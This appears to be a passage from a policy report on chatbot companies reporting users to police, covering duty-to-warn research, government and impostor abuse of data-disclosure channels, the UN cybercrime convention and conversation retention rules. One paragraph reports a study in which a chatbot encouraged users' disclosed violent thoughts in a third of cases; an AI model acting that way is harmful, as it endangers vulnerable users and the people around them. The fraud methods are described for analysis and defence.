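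- About half the states had adopted some version of the rule by 1986, just as crack cocaine reached many American cities and killings rose. The thesis had no consistent measure of crack use, so it combined drug deaths for the earlier years with federal cocaine arrests for the later ones.
- Econometricians have since shown that this kind of model can give misleading averages when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.
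- The effect is very large. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5 per cent rise in all homicides would equal half of the killings by recent patients.

The last point is not decisive, since people who avoided therapy because of the law would not count as recent patients. But it is hard to believe that a rule about rare threats changed the national homicide rate so much. The study is better evidence that compulsory warning had little benefit than that it raised homicides by as much as 5 per cent. A law that clearly saved lives would be unlikely to produce this result.

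### Do people stop confiding?

Edwards suggests two ways the laws could cause killings. Patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or therapists may refuse to see risky patients. The homicide study does not separate these effects. Chatbot users might also hide violent thoughts. The parallel with therapists refusing patients is less obvious, but a company could close the accounts of users it considers risky.

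Surveys of therapists support the idea that patients say less. In 1978, 25 per cent of therapists surveyed noticed more reluctance to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60 per cent thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards, who reports both surveys, warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to be rid of a law that could get them sued. The surveys also asked different questions, so the higher figure in 1993 does not show that the problem was growing.

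Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9 per cent more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws and no effect among adults. Teenagers may well be more afraid of what a therapist will repeat. But adults also have a great deal to lose from a police report, so the lack of an effect among them makes fear of reporting a less convincing explanation for the increase. The study has the same weaknesses as the one on homicide.

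A violent person who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment, but it isn't clear what they lose if they stop confiding in a chatbot. Among the 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where a user disclosed them. These users had come to harm, so the proportion among all users is probably much lower. The same paper cites a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. Scaring people away from a chatbot could therefore remove a harmful influence or a helpful one, depending on the product.

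A therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, so a patient can decide what to reveal, but a chatbot user has to guess what leads to a referral. Someone who only has intrusive thoughts may say nothing, while someone who has never heard of referrals may type out a plan. Reporting catches people who do not expect it, so it may work less well as arrests like the one in Florida become better known.

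OpenAI could partly measure whether fear of being reported discourages users from discussing sensitive subjects. It said publicly in August 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police, and newspapers covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Strasbourg arrest on known dates. The company could check whether conversations about violence, self-harm or mental illness became rarer after each date, compared with conversations about cooking. It would have to look only at totals, because searching for individuals who had gone quiet would create the fear it was trying to measure.

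### The missing error rates

Publishing only the number of referrals would not help much, as the example of 200 reports shows. To estimate how often its referrals are right, a provider would need to learn what the police found in each case: a weapon, a plan, a person in crisis or nothing. Anthropic's report about the man in Namyangju went through the FBI to the Korean police, and no rule required anyone to tell Anthropic the result.

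Missed cases are easier to count. After a killing, a provider can check whether the attacker had an account and whether its software had flagged the account, as OpenAI did for the Las Vegas soldier. Checking every known attacker over several years would show how many had told a chatbot anything. If few had, even a perfect referral system would prevent few attacks.

If a reported user turns out to be harmless, the report may still have been right, because a police visit may have changed that person's mind. The best available test would compare users whom reviewers only just decided to report with users they only just decided not to report. If the reported users later committed fewer violent crimes, the reports probably helped. A company could not run this test alone, because it would need police or court records on people it had decided not to name to the police. Mass shootings are too rare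 to show a difference, so researchers would have to count assaults and threats. OpenAI loosened its reporting criteria after Tumbler Ridge, so researchers could also compare earlier and later cases if the company kept records of the users it did not report.

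## How abusive governments and impostors use disclosure channels

A mistaken report can harm a user even if everyone who handles it is honest, but some of the people who want a provider's data are dishonest. A government may be looking for a critic, and a criminal posing as a police officer may want a victim's address. To get the data, they can use existing laws, write new ones, recruit one of the provider's employees or forge a request.

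### Shi Tao's email

In April 2004 Communist Party officials told Chinese newspapers how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, used his Yahoo email account to send notes of the instructions to a pro-democracy website in the United States. State security officers demanded information about the account, and Yahoo's Chinese business gave them records linking the email to his newspaper's office. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for passing state secrets to foreigners, and he served more than eight.

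Yahoo told the US Congress in 2006 that it had not known what the investigation was about. The next year it admitted that the Chinese order had mentioned state secrets. It apologised and settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another jailed user.

The officers were real and their order was valid in China, so checking their identity would not have helped Shi. They identified him from account data. A chatbot company that protected conversations but gave out IP addresses freely would expose its users in the same way. American law, read literally, would not stop it from giving those addresses to foreign police.

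No comparable case involving a chatbot is widely known. In 2023 police in Gansu, China, detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to invent a story about a train crash, but they traced him through the blog accounts that had posted it. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked public replies on X from xAI's chatbot Grok that insulted President Erdoğan. Neither case required a provider to hand over private conversations. Other cases may have stayed secret, since Yahoo's part in Shi's conviction became public only when campaigners published the court's judgment.

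### American subpoenas for the names of ICE's critics

Democracies also use legal demands to identify critics. An American agency can issue an administrative subpoena itself, and no judge sees it unless the recipient refuses and the agency goes to court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) summarises press reports that the Department of Homeland Security had sent hundreds of these subpoenas to Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta. The department wanted to identify the people behind anonymous accounts that had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, or had shared its agents' locations. Officials confirmed that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of the demands.

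One target had emailed an ICE attorney asking for "common sense and decency" in the case of an immigrant he had read about. He asked a federal court to cancel the subpoena, and the department withdrew it within days. The department never told him whether other demands for his data were outstanding.

The department says in its defence that its officers are in danger. Military.com's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports its claims that one disputed subpoena came from an investigation into threats against ICE officers and the publication of their private details, and that death threats had risen by 8,000 per cent. Some of the targets fit the department's account better than the man with the email, including one who had posted an officer's address, though the address was already public.

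EFF has listed the known demands to technology companies since 2025. Of its 15 entries, the government withdrew the subpoenas in ten, companies handed over data in three, and two were unresolved when EFF published the list. T-Mobile supplied a journalist's data on the day the government issued the subpoena. In seven entries, the government relied on a customs statute. The share of all such subpoenas that are withdrawn is probably lower than ten in 15, because a subpoena usually becomes public only when a user learns of it and sues, or when the company reports it.

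In two of the ten cases, prosecutors replaced the withdrawn subpoena with one from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates crimes in secret. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026) describes subpoenas for critics' banking information as well as their names and addresses. According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked a federal court in Washington in November to stop what it calls a bad-faith investigation involving dozens of such subpoenas. The government has until 14 December to answer, and the hearing is on 6 January.

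One of the ACLU's clients had written "Burn ICE to the ground" on the social network Bluesky. Most readers would take that as a slogan, but a nervous one might not. EFF's list contains no chatbot company, but if the same person had typed it to a chatbot and a reviewer had reported it to the FBI, the government would have the user's name without a subpoena. The user would have nothing to challenge and might never find out.

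### Laws that turn providers into informants

Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to report to the authorities any illegal content or illegal use of their service that they discover. In cases of illegal use, they must also warn the user or restrict or end the user's service, and keep the records.

The reporting duty in Article 14 of China's measures resembles Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but it is not limited to threats to life or safety. That difference matters greatly in a country where criticism can be a crime. The measures forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, so a user in Shanghai who asks DeepSeek to improve a leaflet against one-party rule has given the company something to report. Article 11 forbids providers to unlawfully share what users type, but a report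 under Article 14 is lawful. The number of reports companies make is not known outside China.

Anyone drafting a reporting duty should expect other governments to copy it. If the duty covers crime in general, a state that jails its critics can adopt it word for word and use it against them. A duty limited to killing and serious injury is harder to misuse, though a government can still describe a protest leader as a danger to life.

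Other states gain a hold over foreign companies by requiring them to keep data or staff within reach of the local police.

| Country | What a company must keep there | How the state can press it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Russian citizens' personal data; since a 2021 law, an office if a foreign service has more than 500,000 daily users in the country | Blocking, as with LinkedIn in 2016 |
| Vietnam | Under a 2022 decree, user data for at least 24 months and an office, if the company has ignored the security ministry's requests about unlawful use | Slowing the service, as state telecom companies did to Facebook in 2020 |
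| Turkey | A local representative, for social networks with more than a million daily users | An advertising ban and a cut of up to 90 per cent in bandwidth, including for refusing to identify users suspected of certain crimes |
| India | A compliance officer and a round-the-clock police contact, for social media with more than five million users | Prosecution of the compliance officer |

A company's local staff may give a government more leverage over it than its local servers do. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their stores, after the Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in the country. A government could use the same threat to obtain a user's name. If the data are also stored in the country, the police can order whoever runs the servers to hand over the data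 without going through the company's headquarters.

It is uncertain how far these rules apply to chatbots. The Turkish and Indian rules concern social media, so they probably cover Grok on X but may not cover a chatbot that does not publish its output. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, but both have announced offices in India.

### Employees who work for a government

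A government that expects a company to refuse its requests can try to recruit one of the company's employees. According to American prosecutors, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer at Twitter, looked up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015. The Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of them, so his access gave Saudi Arabia a way to get data on those accounts even if Twitter refused.

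Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him. Ahmad Abouammo, a colleague who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, had accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. A Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical account, and his family believes the leak exposed him.

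A foreign government's agent inside a chatbot company would find the queue of flagged conversations especially useful, because it contains the most alarming things users have written and reviewers need some account details to decide what to do. A company can limit this risk by hiding names until a reviewer decides that a report is justified, and by recording every lookup. Prosecutors found no legitimate business reason for Alzabarah's searches, and an alert for thousands of unexplained lookups would probably have caught him sooner.

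Xinjiang Jin handled Chinese police requests in China for the video company Zoom. In 2020, American prosecutors accused him of giving officers users' details and helping to shut down online meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre. They say his associates opened accounts in dissidents' names and fabricated evidence that people at the meetings supported terrorism or shared child abuse images. Zoom could then shut down the meetings under its ordinary safety rules. Jin has not stood trial.

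### False complaints against dissidents

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a more recent account of the same tactic. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The user described a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic on X, in which operators posted abuse under his posts, provoked him into arguing, and then sent X thousands of complaints about his replies. Some complaints against other targets included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

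Some operators posed as US immigration officers and warned a dissident, who apparently lived in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Others forged papers from a US county court and sent them to a social media platform to try to get content removed. According to the user, a security official noted that nobody had followed that attempt through but thought the method had potential.

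OpenAI could check only part of this. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints or that the complaints caused the restriction. An official who writes reports for superiors also has reason to exaggerate. The user's claims are still broadly credible, because OpenAI found fake profiles and unusual hashtags online that matched the user's descriptions.

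A chatbot provider should be less vulnerable than X to a forged screenshot, since it can compare the screenshot with its own log. But the log will not help if someone breaks into a dissident's account, or opens one in her name, and types a detailed bomb threat so that the provider's reviewers report her. The conversation would be real, and only the login records might show that somebody else wrote it. Before reporting, a reviewer should check whether the login came from a new device or country and whether the threat fits the rest of the account.

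OpenAI learned about the Chinese operations by reading a user's conversations. A provider unable to read them could not have exposed the campaign.

### Forged emergency requests

Impostors prefer emergency requests because these carry no judge's signature and leave the company little time to check. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, reported during the first widely publicised wave of forgeries that any American police force can send an emergency request. The impostors broke into the email of police forces, often foreign ones, and used it to write to technology companies. SoyaCincau, citing a Bloomberg investigation, lists Apple, Google, Snap, Twitter, Meta and Discord among the companies that gave data to impostors. The impostors used the data to harass, blackmail and sexually extort people, including minors.

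By November 2024 the FBI was warning police forces worldwide that criminals were selling stolen police email accounts for use in fake requests for user data. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found one seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request, claimed to control government email addresses in more than 25 countries and offered refunds. The table compares the earlier cases at Apple and Meta with later investigations by 404 Media and by WIRED, whose findings TechSpot summarises.

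| Company | What the impostor did | What the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, 2021 | Sent fake emergency requests | Addresses, phone numbers, email and IP addresses |
| Verizon | Posed as police from an ordinary private email address | A victim's address and call records; the suspect then drove, with a knife, to where he thought the victim lived |
| Charter, 2025 | Wrote from jaxsheriff.us instead of the real jaxsheriff.org, with real officers' names and a faked phone number | A New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address, within minutes |
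| Amazon | Sent a fake request by email | Nothing, after staff who phoned to check noticed irregularities |

A member of the group that tricked Charter told WIRED that it had made as many as 500 such requests, but may have exaggerated. Kodex, which runs a portal where police register before they send requests, has a firmer figure. Of 1,597 emergency requests in a year, 485, or 30 per cent, failed a second check, though some of those may have come from real officers who did not complete it. Most companies have no such system. Kodex reviewed a directory of more than 700 companies' legal teams and found that over 80 per cent still accepted requests by email.

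OpenAI takes police requests through Kodex. At the same failure rate, about eight of the 28 emergency requests it received in the first half of 2026 would have failed. That could partly explain why the company granted so few in the previous half-year.

When police request data through a portal, the weak point becomes the officer's login. *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), published by the security company Dataminr, reports that in February 2026 a seller advertised access to Kodex for $2,000 and American police email accounts for $1,000, with forged identification for another $500. The group behind the Charter fraud told WIRED that it had used stolen Kodex accounts until Kodex locked it out. The group also claimed to be negotiating with a deputy whose private details were online, offering to remove them if he rented out his access.

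Miller-Osborn recommends that companies phone the police department on its publicly listed number, which would have stopped most of the known frauds. Calling the number in an impostor's email only reaches the impostor, and callers can fake the number shown on an incoming call. The check takes a few minutes, or longer if the department is small and it is the middle of the night. It won't expose a corrupt officer, so the company should ask for a supervisor. For a foreign police force, the company may also need someone who speaks the language.

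If a request claims that a user is about to kill someone, a chatbot provider can also check the user's recent conversations for signs of it, which a telephone company cannot do. This works less well for a kidnapping or a missing person, where the user may be the victim and the conversations may be innocent.

Schneier's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* compares these requests to back doors in encryption, which he has long argued criminals will use too. The comparison is fair as a warning, but a back door can expose everyone at once, while each forged request exposes one or a few people and a careful employee can stop it. Better verification can make impostors rare, but it would not have stopped the officers who sought Shi Tao's data, because they were genuine.

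### Safeguards against a real police force

Human rights law provides a test for demands from genuine authorities. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only under a clear, public law (legality), for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's lives, and no more than that aim requires (necessity and proportionality). Human rights bodies apply similar tests to privacy. The order for Shi's details fails the first two parts of the test, because nobody could have known that a newspaper's instructions were a state secret, and sparing the party embarrassment is not a legitimate aim. Investigating threats against ICE officers is a legitimate aim, but it does not require identifying a man who sent a polite email.

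The covenant binds states rather than companies, though, and China has signed but not ratified it. A company has to apply the test itself and be willing to refuse requests that fail it.

The Global Network Initiative was set up to help companies do that. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after the outcry over Shi. Members promise to read government demands narrowly, ask for them in writing with the legal authority stated, and contest those that appear unlawful. They also promise to assess the risks to users before putting data or staff in a country. Independent assessors examine how each member carries out these promises.

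Under these promises, Yahoo would have had to ask more questions in 2004, but the initiative cannot protect an employee from arrest, and it depends on what members are allowed to disclose. EFF left in 2013 because secrecy rules prevented companies from telling it about American surveillance. The principles also deal mainly with government demands, so the promise to read demands narrowly does not apply when a company volunteers a conversation.

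Keeping data and staff out of a country protects users better, since the local police then have no employees to threaten or data to seize. Blocking rules and the slow treaty process can also protect data held abroad. Google closed its mainland Chinese search service in 2010 after hackers targeted activists' email accounts. The drawback is that people there lose the service or turn to a domestic one. A dissident in China who cannot use ChatGPT openly is left with chatbots that fall under Article 14. A company with no local staff is also less able to judge whether a reported emergency in that country is genuine.

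Where courts are independent, telling the user has worked well. According to EFF, Meta wrote to ICE in September 2025 that the agency lacked the legal authority for two subpoenas about accounts in Pennsylvania. Meta still told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. The users went to court with the ACLU's help, and ICE withdrew the subpoenas. A user without a lawyer might have lost by default. In 2017 Twitter itself sued over a subpoena about an account critical of immigration policy, and the government withdrew the subpoena the next day. EFF wants other companies to do the same as Twitter.

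### The UN cybercrime convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could give police an official route for urgent requests that would be much harder to forge than an email. Article 41, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires each country that joins to run a contact point that is open day and night. Its tasks include helping to provide "electronic data to avert an emergency", which the convention defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

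If Vietnamese police urgently wanted to see a conversation held by a company in Ireland, and both countries were members of the network, Vietnam's contact point would ask Ireland's. The Irish authorities would either assist with the request or, if Irish law allowed, get the data themselves. The company would deal only with the Irish government. The network serves criminal investigations, so police who are only worried about someone may not be able to use it.

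Human rights groups object that the convention reaches far beyond hacking. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Insulting the president of Turkey carries up to four years, so it would qualify if Turkey joined. Under Article 42, one state can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days, even if the user's conduct is legal in the country where the data are held, though states may enter a reservation that limits this for some offences. The requesting state can also ask that nobody tell the user. Under Article 27, each member must be able to order any provider offering services there to hand over subscriber information, much the same kind of information that Yahoo gave China about Shi.

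*The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports fears that autocratic governments will use the UN cybercrime treaty for political repression. It also says that Iran forced votes on deleting human rights safeguards and lost every one. Among the safeguards that survived, Article 40(22) removes any duty to help if there are substantial grounds to believe that a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. Article 36 lets a state withhold personal data if its own privacy law forbids the transfer. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia first asked for a broader treaty, which would have covered extremism and "discrediting the authorities".

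Supporters of the convention say that many countries need the help. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, notes that states with very different politics signed it because they saw opportunities for cooperation. The European Commission argues, in a text reproduced by EU Monitor, that the convention is compatible with existing treaties, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has 80 members.

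Both sides have a point, because the safeguards let a government refuse a request but do not require it to. An Irish judge can refuse a request about a critic, but two governments that jail critics can help each other, and the convention leaves judicial review to their own laws. A user's protection would therefore depend on where the company keeps its data and staff, which makes localisation rules more dangerous.

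For now the convention changes little because it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that only three countries had ratified it. Seventy-one states and the EU signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to the United Nations, and 96 countries have now signed. The United States, home of most large chatbot companies, has not.

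Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that would cover extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and would extend electronic surveillance. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. It also wants to make companies liable for providing technical support if they should have known that criminals were using their services. That could push chatbot companies to report users to any government whose laws the users might have broken. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and want evidence of a gap before anyone adds new offences. States will discuss the proposals at a UN meeting in January, though they have not yet agreed how far civil-society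 groups may take part in overseeing the convention itself.

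## How long conversations should be kept

A government, an impostor or a spy on the staff can obtain only the conversations that a company still has. Deleting conversations early would stop many people who abuse disclosure channels, but it would also stop some who have good reasons to see them.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the Florida case in the OECD's incident monitor, in which OpenAI reported a man's threats against his former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages, and said the repeated chats made his threats credible. A reviewer who saw only his latest message might have taken it for an outburst. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

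TechSpot also describes a teenager, R.K.C. in court records, who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father meant by saying that a million-dollar settlement might not make him happy. His own lawyers say the messages did not affect the outcome.

### The police case and the privacy case

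Police argue that they usually become involved late, when a victim complains weeks or months after the suspect typed the relevant messages. A warrant cannot recover messages the company has erased, and a preservation request freezes only what still exists when it arrives. If OpenAI had deleted the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations 30 days after closing her account, nobody outside the company could now check whether its reviewers had misjudged them.

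Data protection lawyers start from the purpose for which the data was collected. The company collected the conversation to answer a question, so it needs another reason to keep the text afterwards. The possibility that police might one day want it is too broad a reason, because it applies to almost anything anyone writes and would justify keeping everything forever.

Stored conversations can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* argues that laws requiring companies to announce a breach take effect too late, because the damage depends on how much sensitive data the company was holding and in what form.

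Retention rules can serve both police and privacy interests, because police need the conversations of a few suspects, while most of the privacy risk comes from storing everyone else's. The case for keeping conversations is therefore strongest for those a reviewer has already found alarming, and weakest for the ordinary chats that make up nearly all of the log.

### What European law allows

Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than its purposes require. The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so each company has to choose a period, tell users what it is and defend it to a regulator.

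The Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. Digi had copied customers' data into a test database while repairing a fault and then forgot to delete the copy, which a hacker later accessed. The Court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. A similar limit would likely apply to a chatbot company that copies conversations to improve a safety classifier.

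Other judgments limit what governments can order companies to keep. In 2014 the Court struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. In 2016 it held that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such records in their own laws either. It later allowed some exceptions, including:

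- general retention for a limited time, when a state faces a serious threat to its national security;
- retention aimed at particular groups of people or places, to fight serious crime;
- general retention of IP addresses, under conditions that the Court relaxed in 2024;
- a "quick freeze" of data that a company already holds.

These cases concerned records of who contacted whom, which reveal less than the text of a conversation. In 2020 the Court extended its ban to laws that make hosting providers keep personal data about all their users. If chatbots count as hosting services, a European government could not require OpenAI to store everyone's conversations in case the police want them. OpenAI could still store them for its own purposes, subject only to the GDPR's vaguer test.

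### Laws that require companies to keep logs

| Rule | What a company must keep | For how long | Does it apply to chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Logs of its computer systems | 180 days | Yes, if the company serves users in India |
| India, data protection rules of 2025 | Personal data, traffic data and logs of their use | At least a year | Yes, after a transition period |
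| Britain, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Communications data that a notice specifies, without content | Up to 12 months | Only if the company counts as a telecommunications operator and receives a notice |
| Canada, Bill C-22 as introduced | Metadata of types that regulations would set | Up to a year | Only if the government names chatbot companies as "core providers" |
| EU, AI Act | Automatic event logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Rarely |

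CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued its 2022 directions to obtain logs for investigating hacking. A provider would satisfy them by recording that an account logged in at 14:05 from a certain IP address, without keeping any of the conversation.

India's 2025 rules go much further. They require companies to keep personal data for at least a year so that the state can request it. Read literally, this includes what users type, so a company would have to keep a conversation for at least a year even if the user deleted it. The government published the rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with this requirement. The EU's Court of Justice would almost certainly strike down a European law in the same terms.

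Canada's lawful access bill, which Parliament was still considering in November, would not require anyone to store the text of conversations, but metadata kept for a year would still show when a person used a chatbot and from where.

The AI Act's log rules apply only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and are meant to let companies and regulators trace malfunctions. A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside that class. An employer that used one to rank applicants would have to keep the logs it controls for six months, but OpenAI has no reason under these rules to keep a private user's chats.

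Many European governments want to bring back general retention in some form. In its 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the European Commission promised to assess new EU rules, and several governments want them to cover online services as well as telephone companies. No such law was in force by December 2026. Germany's justice ministry proposed in late 2025 that internet providers should keep IP addresses for three months, a period it hopes the Court's newer case law will allow.

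That proposal matters to chatbot companies although it does not apply to them. An IP address in a chat log can be linked to a person only if the internet provider still has a record of which customer was using it. Once the provider deletes that record, the address in the chatbot company's log is much less useful to the police.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

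On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. The order covered conversations that users had asked the company to delete and those subject to a legal right to erasure, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Within days she refused to narrow it because she thought it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate.

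The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. So OpenAI could still delete the chats of a large company's employees, but not those of private users, even paying ones. When users found out, one complaint on X drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

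#### Europeans and the GDPR

The order had no geographical exception, so it also covered European users until 9 October 2025, when Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty and let OpenAI stop storing European conversations. For more than four months, OpenAI therefore kept European conversations that it would otherwise have erased.

OpenAI's page about the dispute includes the question of whether the order violated the GDPR. The company answered that it was complying because "we must follow the law", and that the newspaper's demand did not meet its privacy standards. It did not say whether it thought the storage was lawful in Europe, where an American order does not count as a legal obligation.

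OpenAI had a better argument available under the GDPR, because the right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A company may also have a legitimate interest in obeying the court that is hearing its case. These grounds could justify keeping a limited set of European conversations, but they are a weak justification for keeping all of them. The October agreement weakens it further, because the publishers were able to continue their case without the European data. No European regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the matter.

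Some deleted chats remained in storage after the agreement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI must keep the non-European data it had already set aside, and keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that the parties chose. The data it set aside begins in April 2025, a month before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April had not yet been erased in May.

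#### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

Preserving a conversation is less intrusive than giving it to the opposing party in a lawsuit. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, and later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

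Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought Wang had protected it enough. She had cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, required OpenAI to remove identifying details, and relied on a court order that limits who may see the conversations. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephone calls the government secretly records.

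On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The additional logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered" and report that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential meeting that week.

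The coverage of these production orders mentions no exclusion for Europeans, so the logs may well contain their conversations. Removing names gives only partial protection. In 2006 AOL released search records with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. A chatbot conversation usually reveals more about a person than a list of searches does.

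In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and for hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

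Ordinary storage exposed more people to the publishers' lawyers than the preservation order did, though the order caused the outcry. OpenAI has said that the 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, so it already had them when Wang issued the order. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the company keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Most of the people in the sample had probably never tried to delete anything.

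### What companies keep now

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the retention periods for the companies' consumer services. Microsoft gives a default period for its Copilot chatbot. Meta sets no fixed period in its general privacy policy and promises to keep data only as long as it needs it.

| Company | Saved conversations | Deleted by the user | Temporary or incognito | Flagged or reviewed |
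|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them; up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training | Up to 30 days, with similar exceptions | No separate period; not used for training | Up to two years for the text and seven for safety scores |
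| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months or no limit | Reviewed copies stay for up to three years | 72 hours | Up to three years |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default | The user can delete at any time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | No fixed limit | Not stated | The sealed processor for Incognito Chat keeps no copy | Not stated |

The 30-day period for deleted chats is a convention. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, which suggests that a large service can work with far less. Google says it needs the three days to answer the user, recover from a system failure and protect people. It keeps reviewed chats much longer, but unlinks them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so those copies would not help the police or a user who wanted to contest a decision.

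Anthropic is unusually specific about how long it keeps flagged conversations, although the periods are long and an automated flag alone can start them. The seven-year period for safety scores is hard to defend because, after two years, the company may still have a score that marks a user as dangerous but no longer have the text that could show the user was writing a crime novel.

In *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period for users who allow training. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* recommends that companies let people agree to help improve a model without also agreeing to longer storage. Anthropic keeps deleted chats out of future training, but users have to remember to delete them.

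### A schedule by type of log

A single retention period for all conversations would be a poor policy, because a short one would destroy evidence about dangerous users and a long one would expose everyone else's conversations. The schedule below is one reasonable compromise, assuming that the company can read its users' conversations and that no law requires a longer period.

| Log | Period | Reason | Cost |
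|---|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations | Until the user deletes them, or 18 months after the user last opened them | They exist for the user's benefit | Some users lose old work despite a warning |
| Deleted and temporary conversations | 30 days | Safety software can connect messages from several weeks | A plan spread over months is visible only in pieces |
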